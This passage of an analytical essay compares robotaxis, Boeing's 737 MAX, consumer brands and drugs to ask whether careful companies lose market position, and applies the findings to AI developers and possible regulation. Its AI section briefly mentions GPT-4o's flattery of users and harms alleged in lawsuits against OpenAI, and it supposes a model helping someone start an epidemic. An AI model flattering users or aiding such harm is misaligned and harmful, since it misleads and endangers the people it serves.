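Waymo could take this long only because its owner was willing to lose money. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and some smaller ventures, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Xinhua reports that Alphabet as a whole made an operating profit of $40.58 billion that quarter. The division's loss reduced Alphabet's profit by only about 5 percent.

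Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, nearly a fifth of what General Motors would otherwise have earned before interest and tax. General Motors supported Cruise for eight years before closing it, but each further year would have taken a much larger part of its income. Uber's main business lost money the whole time the company had a self-driving unit.

Funding is the main alternative explanation for Waymo's success. A hasty company owned by Alphabet might have survived a suspension, and a careful one owned by Uber might have run out of money before it carried a passenger. Four companies are too few to separate the effects of caution and funding. The safest conclusion is that caution did not prevent a well-funded company from taking the lead, and that two companies with less money failed even though they hurried.

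Waymo has not proved that its patient approach will be profitable, either. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. Investors value the company at $126 billion because they expect profits it has not yet made.

### Did one company's crash hurt the others?

People in the industry often say that one company's crash sets everyone back. If so, a careful company would suffer from its rivals' haste and benefit less from its own care.

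Public opinion surveys give some support to this claim. The American Automobile Association found that the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in spring 2018. Uber's crash and the death of a Tesla driver using Autopilot both happened between the two surveys, so the rise can't be attributed to Uber alone. After Uber's crash, Toyota briefly stopped its tests on public roads, and the start-up nuTonomy did the same in Boston at the city's request.

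Officials mostly punished the company responsible. Arizona suspended Uber but let Waymo carry on, and nine days after Herzberg's death Waymo announced plans to buy up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar. In 2023 California suspended Cruise's permits and left Waymo's in force. In early 2024 the state took a closer look at Waymo's application to expand, but approved it on 1 March.

The collision hurt careful driverless-car companies, but only briefly. Waymo's rides grew about 25-fold in the two years around Cruise's collapse. They might have grown even faster without the collision, which may have frightened passengers and made city governments wary, though these effects are hard to measure. But any such harm to Waymo was smaller than the benefit of losing its main competitor in San Francisco.

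### Which conditions hold for AI models

Waymo survived despite its caution because officials could withdraw a hasty rival's permit, the public could see failures and tell which company was responsible, and Waymo's owner was patient. These conditions hold only partly for general AI models.

American developers do not need a permit to release a frontier model, whereas makers of medicines and aircraft need approval before they can sell their products. The government came closest to withdrawing a permit when it suspended Fable 5, and it had to improvise by using export controls. California already had rules for driverless cars, so it could restrict the specific kind of driving that had gone wrong.

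Permits also work less well when companies can go elsewhere. Uber left California for Arizona, and Kothari notes that the vast majority of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions. A robotaxi in Texas cannot pick up passengers in San Francisco, but an AI company can serve customers almost anywhere from computers in the place with the fewest restrictions, unless the customers' own government blocks it.

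Some AI failures, such as GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's sexualised images, are as visible as a car crash. Others, such as the harms alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI, happen in private or have several causes. Even when crashes are visible, comparing car companies requires knowing how far their cars drove. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published its driverless mileage for the years it studied. Comparing AI developers would similarly require them to report how often people use their models for a given purpose and how often something goes wrong.

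Most AI models resemble Tesla's driver assistance more than a robotaxi, because their developers tell users to check the answers and can say that a human was in charge when something goes wrong. Tesla kept selling Autopilot for years on that basis. This defence is weaker for AI agents that carry out long tasks alone, so the companies that sell them may be held responsible more often, as robotaxi companies are.

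Only some AI developers have the funding to wait a long time for a return. Google can pay for a delay out of its search profits. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown they can afford a delay of weeks, but both need revenue to pay for their computers. Waymo tested its cars on the road for about eight years before it first removed the driver, and no AI company that depends on outside investors has tried anything comparable.

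The first two conditions are also weaker for AI than for cars, because the worst harms from AI could continue after a product is withdrawn. Cruise lost its permits after its car injured one person, early enough to prevent many other injuries. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, officials could withdraw the model the next day and the careful developers might well gain its customers, but the epidemic would continue.

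## Aircraft and medicines: what hurry and lateness cost

Officials can also check a product before anyone sells it, as they do with new aircraft and medicines. Both industries are old enough to show what happened to companies that hurried and to companies that entered the market late. Boeing's 737 MAX, which it built in response to a rival, shows how much a company can lose by hurrying, and studies of consumer goods and drugs estimate the losses from entering late.

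### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large passenger jets, and their best-selling models are the 737 and the A320. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, an A320 with new engines that would burn about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft, which would not have been ready until about the end of the decade. Airbus collected more than 1,000 orders for the neo in seven months. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing jets for more than a decade, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. It also agreed to take 100 of Boeing's 737s with new engines, although Boeing had not yet decided to build them. Boeing's board approved that aircraft, the 737 MAX, on 30 August.

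Boeing told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. Such training is expensive and takes pilots off their routes. Boeing promised Southwest, its biggest 737 customer, $1 million off each MAX if its pilots did need the training, which came to $150 million on Southwest's first order. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, competition with the neo also pushed Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule.

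The promise about training gave Boeing a reason to play down anything new in the MAX, including flight-control software called MCAS. The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that one failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

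Federal guidance let Boeing assume that pilots would react to such a fault within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this result. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and that an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157. Both times, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS and the pilots could not regain control. The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, although its own analysis suggested there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's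 lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare the readings from both sensors. The FAA then required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

Hurry is only part of the explanation for the crashes. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, quotes the committee's view that they "were not the result of a singular failure". Airbus was not necessarily the more careful company, since the A320 stands higher off the ground and larger engines fitted under its wings more easily.

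### What the crashes cost Boeing

In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion, made up of $8.3 billion in compensation for airlines and $10.3 billion in extra production costs. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA, and most of that was also compensation for airlines.

Deliveries show how Boeing's position changed against its only large rival.

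| Year | Boeing | Airbus | Boeing's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| 2023 | 528 | 735 | 42% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% |
| January to October 2026 | 524 | 612 | 46% |

In 2019 Boeing delivered 426 fewer aircraft than the year before, but Airbus delivered only 63 more. Airbus could not build many more planes at short notice and had already promised those it was building, so most of Boeing's customers had to wait or keep older planes flying. Boeing therefore lost far more deliveries through its hurry than Airbus gained, at least at first.

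The later figures also have other causes. The pandemic cut demand in 2020, when airlines cancelled more than 600 MAX orders. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and the FAA limited production while Boeing improved its quality control. A strike stopped most of Boeing's production for several weeks that autumn.

Boeing has since won back most of its share. Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026) reports 165 new orders in October, 150 of them for the MAX. But Boeing will miss its goal of delivering 500 MAX aircraft in 2026. It is holding production at 47 a month and plans to cut about 5 percent of its commercial aircraft staff, according to KIRO 7's *Boeing’s 737 MAX deliveries fall to lowest monthly total since November 2025* (2026).

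Airbus has production trouble too. Its 2026 target is about 870 aircraft (APA, *Airbus vor hektischem Endspurt*, 2026). *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (Reuters, 2026) calculates that Airbus must deliver 160 in December to reach that target. Its record for one month is 138 (Corry, *Airbus needs 160 to 166 aircraft deliveries in December*, 2026). Airlines that want to leave Boeing still have to wait for Airbus.

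### What a slower answer would have cost

Boeing had to respond to the Airbus A320neo, since even American Airlines was ready to leave Boeing. But it could have announced the 737 MAX in 2011 and then taken longer to finish it. If it had spent the 20 months of the grounding making the same corrections before the first delivery, it would have put roughly 387 deliveries at risk, the number airlines received in the 22 months before the grounding.

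If Airbus had taken all of those sales, Boeing would have lost about $3.9 billion, assuming a profit of $10 million per plane. At that profit, Boeing would have had to lose 1,860 sales to match the $18.6 billion cost of the grounding. That is more than three years of production at its present rate. The actual loss would probably have been well under $3.9 billion, because Airbus had few planes to spare and Boeing could have kept selling the older 737. But an airline that trains its pilots and mechanics on Airbus jets may keep buying them for decades, so some lost customers would have cost Boeing more than one order.

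The most important precautions would have taken less than 20 months. If Boeing had given every airline Southwest's terms, simulator training for those 387 planes would have cost it $387 million, about 2 percent of what the grounding cost. Boeing's managers did not know that the planes would crash, so they had to weigh a known expense against a possible one. Even leaving aside the 346 deaths, spending $387 million made financial sense if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by a little over two percentage points. A delay costing $3.9 billion would have had to lower it by about 21 points to make sense financially.

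### The square-root rule

Boeing is one company, and its rival could not expand quickly. The usual evidence on how entering a market late affects market share comes from studies of many brands. In *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands* (1986), Urban, Carter and colleagues compared 82 brands in 24 kinds of household product, such as liquid detergent and anti-dandruff shampoo. They interviewed at least 300 shoppers about each kind and estimated market shares from the brand each person had last bought.

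Let *S* be the share of the *n*th brand to enter a market divided by the share of the first. Urban and colleagues estimated that

*S* = *n*^(−0.48) × *P*^1.14 × *A*^0.27.

*P* measures how much people who know both brands prefer the later one, and *A* compares spending on advertising. Both equal 1 if the brands are level. The exponent on *n* is close to minus one half, so for equally good and equally advertised brands the formula becomes

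*S* ≈ 1/√*n*.

So the second brand gets about 71 percent of the first brand's market share (1/√2), and the third gets about 58 percent of it (1/√3). If nobody else enters, the shares are as follows.

| Brands in the market | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 59% | 41% | | |
| Three | 44% | 31% | 25% | |
| Four | 36% | 25% | 21% | 18% |

These gaps can last a long time. The second brands in the sample had been on sale for nearly 26 years on average. *Order of Market Entry*, a 1995 review of such research, finds that the pioneer's advantage declines in mature markets, but slowly.

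A better product can overcome the gap. By the formula, the second brand catches up with the first if people who know both prefer it by about 34 percent, and the third brand needs a margin of about 59 percent. Rolaids, the third antacid in the sample, had more than twice the pioneer's preference score and 1.6 times its advertising. The model predicted that it would outsell the second brand.

The number of years between one brand's entry and the next had no clear effect on market share. If that is right, a careful company loses ground when its delay lets a competitor enter before it, and a longer delay does little further harm unless it lets in another. *Investigating the Relationship Between Time in Market and Pioneering Advantage* reanalyses the same data and argues instead that a pioneer's advantage grows with the time it has the market to itself.

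### The pioneers that failed

The square-root rule describes brands that survived. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argue that this makes being first look better than it is, because failed pioneers are missing from the data and people may remember a later brand as the first. For example, Urban's team listed Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had launched 14 years earlier.

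Golder and Tellis identified the real pioneers by searching old magazines and books for reports written while each market was still new. In the 36 product categories for which they calculated results, 47 percent of pioneers had failed and only four still led their markets. Pioneers averaged 10 percent of the market when failures were counted as zero, and 19 percent when only survivors were counted. Earlier studies had found roughly 30 percent, so their omission of failed pioneers explains about half of the gap between that figure and 10 percent.

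They also looked at early leaders, the companies with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. These did much better than the pioneers. Only 8 percent had failed, their average share was 28 percent, and more than half still led their markets. The early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

A company can therefore miss the beginning of a market and still win it, provided it is ready when most customers arrive. That helps a careful company only if it can tell when they will arrive. Google had Meena ready before chatbots became popular, but was still holding back its successor, LaMDA, when ChatGPT popularized them. OpenAI resembles an early leader more than a pioneer, since companies had sold simpler chatbots for years.

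### Medicines

Medicines are a better comparison because every new drug has to go through safety testing. Researchers also know exactly when each drug went on sale and can compare drugs that work in similar ways.

Régnier and Ridley (2015), in *Forecasting Market Share in the United States Pharmaceutical Market*, studied 50 drugs that were second, third or fourth in their class and offered little or no improvement on earlier ones. Régnier worked for the drug maker Novartis. Each three months of delay lowered the second drug's peak market share by 0.9 percentage points, for delays of up to three and a half years. Delay mattered much less for the third and fourth drugs.

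Entering the market third instead of second lowered a drug's peak share more than a few months' delay did. With the same share of promotional spending, a third drug's peak share was 18 points below that of a second drug that never faced a third. When a third drug does arrive, the second loses 6 points, so the gap is 12 points if neither was delayed. A second drug would have to be more than three years late to lose that much.

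*Pharma's first-to-market advantage* (Cha and Yu, 2014), a study by the consultancy McKinsey, found a smaller advantage in a larger sample of 492 drug launches. Ten years after the first drug in a class went on sale, its market share was on average 6 percentage points higher than if all the drugs in the class had equal shares. The second, third, fourth and fifth drugs did about equally well by this measure. A lead of three years or more was fairly valuable, but a lead of a year or less gave no advantage. The study excluded drugs with annual sales of $100 million or less, so it may overstate the advantage for the reason Golder and Tellis give.

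Two other consultancies have studied longer delays. L.E.K. Consulting's *When Is It Too Late?* covers 189 later drugs that American regulators approved between 2012 and 2023. Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success* describes a 2013 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) study of 53 drugs in 15 classes.

| Study | Delay or lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Régnier and Ridley | Each extra three months for the second drug | 0.9 points off its peak share |
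| Cha and Yu | First drug leads by a year or less | No advantage |
| Cha and Yu | First drug leads by three years or more | Fairly large advantage |
| L.E.K. Consulting | Later drug arrives within two years | About $1.12 billion in US sales in its fifth year |
| L.E.K. Consulting | Later drug arrives after two years | About $380 million |
| BCG | Strong later drug arrives two to five years late | 38% of the sales value it could have achieved |
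| BCG | Strong later drug arrives more than five years late | About 17% |

The differences that L.E.K. and BCG found may not be due to delay alone. Companies probably develop their most promising drugs fastest, and an early follower may also have chosen a larger market. Régnier and Ridley deal with this problem best, because they compare drugs of similar quality, but their sample is small. Together, the studies suggest that a drug delayed by a few months loses little market share unless the delay lets a rival enter the market before it.

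Those months still cost sales. The World Economic Forum's *Why launching a new drug first is key* (2015) describes a voucher that cuts the American review of a drug from about ten months to six. One voucher from the scheme, which Ridley helped create, sold for $350 million in August 2015. Four months of sales for a drug that earns $1 billion a year come to about $333 million. Ridley estimates that launching four months sooner also adds 1.2 points of peak share, worth about $12 million in the peak year. Even if that gain lasted ten years, it would total $120 million. In the terms of the earlier example of a model delayed by three months, the direct cost of waiting is therefore nearly three times the relative loss.

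### How often a better drug overtakes the first

Later drugs lead more than half of the classes in Cha and Yu's study. Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, was the fifth in its class and came nine years after the first, yet its peak annual sales were double those of the others. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) studied 13 brands in two markets, and in both an innovative latecomer had overtaken the pioneer.

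Most late drugs do not manage this. L.E.K. Consulting found that only 22 of the 189 drugs it studied sold more than their order of entry predicted, and even those did not necessarily outsell the first drug. None of the 22 was among the more than 40 drugs from smaller companies. About a quarter of the 22 stood out for safety rather than effectiveness. The diabetes drug Farxiga, for example, did not have the amputation warning carried by earlier drugs of its type.

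Those doctors could compare trial results and official warnings, which buyers of AI models mostly lack. *Do Pharmaceutical Sales Respond to Scientific Evidence?* argues that published clinical results contributed significantly to a change of market leader. Entering a market first seems to matter more when products are nearly identical. *Biosimilar competition in European markets of TNF-alpha inhibitors* reports that in some European markets, the first biosimilar (a close copy of a biological medicine) to arrive kept more than 70 percent of sales.

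### Why required trials change the contest

A drug company normally has to test a new medicine for safety in a small group, then for its effects in patients, and then in larger trials. The testing takes years and is expensive, but rivals cannot skip it to sell their own version sooner, so it gives them much less of an advantage than a voluntary delay would.

Rivals develop similar drugs at the same time. In a Tufts University study of 40 drug classes, reported by Pharmaceutical Executive, 83 percent of the later drugs had at least begun the second stage of trials before the first drug in their class won American approval. Approval rules remove the penalty only for the caution they require, so a company that runs longer trials than required can still lose its place.

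They also depend on who does the checking. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. In a 2016 survey that the House committee obtained, 39 percent of the employees who answered reported possible undue pressure in that work. The committee also found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. Airbus and Boeing both needed approval, but that requirement did not stop Boeing from hurrying, because Boeing controlled much of what the FAA knew.

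The rules gave Boeing a reason to hide the problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) notes that the FAA approved the MAX as the twelfth variation on the original 737. The more the MAX resembled its predecessors, the less training regulators would demand. A clear description of MCAS might have led them to require more training, which would have broken Boeing's promise to airlines.

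Regulators can also miss dangers and delay useful products. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, about 330 more people die when its review takes four months longer. The average delay before new medicines reached 30 European markets was 37.2 months in 2000 and still 11.8 months in 2017, according to *Changes in launch delay and availability of pharmaceuticals in 30 European markets*. Some of that delay came from price negotiations and companies' own choices rather than from approval.

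### How AI differs

AI models go out of date far sooner than aircraft or drugs, so a delay takes up a larger share of their useful life. A four-month delay takes about 3 percent off a drug's ten years on the market, while a six-week delay takes nearly a quarter off the life of a model that stays competitive for six months. But an AI company that waits may trail its rivals for less time than an aircraft or drug maker would, because its next model gives it another chance to lead.

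AI customers can also switch suppliers more easily. An airline that changes from Boeing to Airbus has to retrain its pilots, while a software company can often switch models with a small change to its code. Few businesses switch in a given year, but new spending was enough to put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, the reverse of what the square-root rule predicts. The rule also mispredicts chatbot traffic. Claude and Google's Bard opened to users in the same month, but Google's chatbot now gets about twice as many visits.

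The largest difference between these industries and AI is how soon a hasty company is penalized. Investigators traced both MAX crashes to one piece of software within months, and regulators grounded every plane that used it. Drug trials compare patients who took the medicine with patients who did not. Nobody can make that comparison for a teenager who confided in a chatbot, or easily prove which model helped to plan an attack. An AI company that hurried as Boeing did could expect a smaller or later penalty, so Boeing's $18.6 billion is a poor guide to what it would lose.

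Required trials could protect careful AI developers from hasty ones, as robotaxi permits did for Waymo, but drug trials would be hard to copy. A drug has a few approved uses, whereas people use one AI model for millions of tasks. Some models would also stop being competitive before a ten-month review ended. A regulator could instead approve a developer's testing procedures and let the company apply them to each new model. That would be faster, but it would leave much of the checking to the company's own employees, as the FAA did at Boeing.
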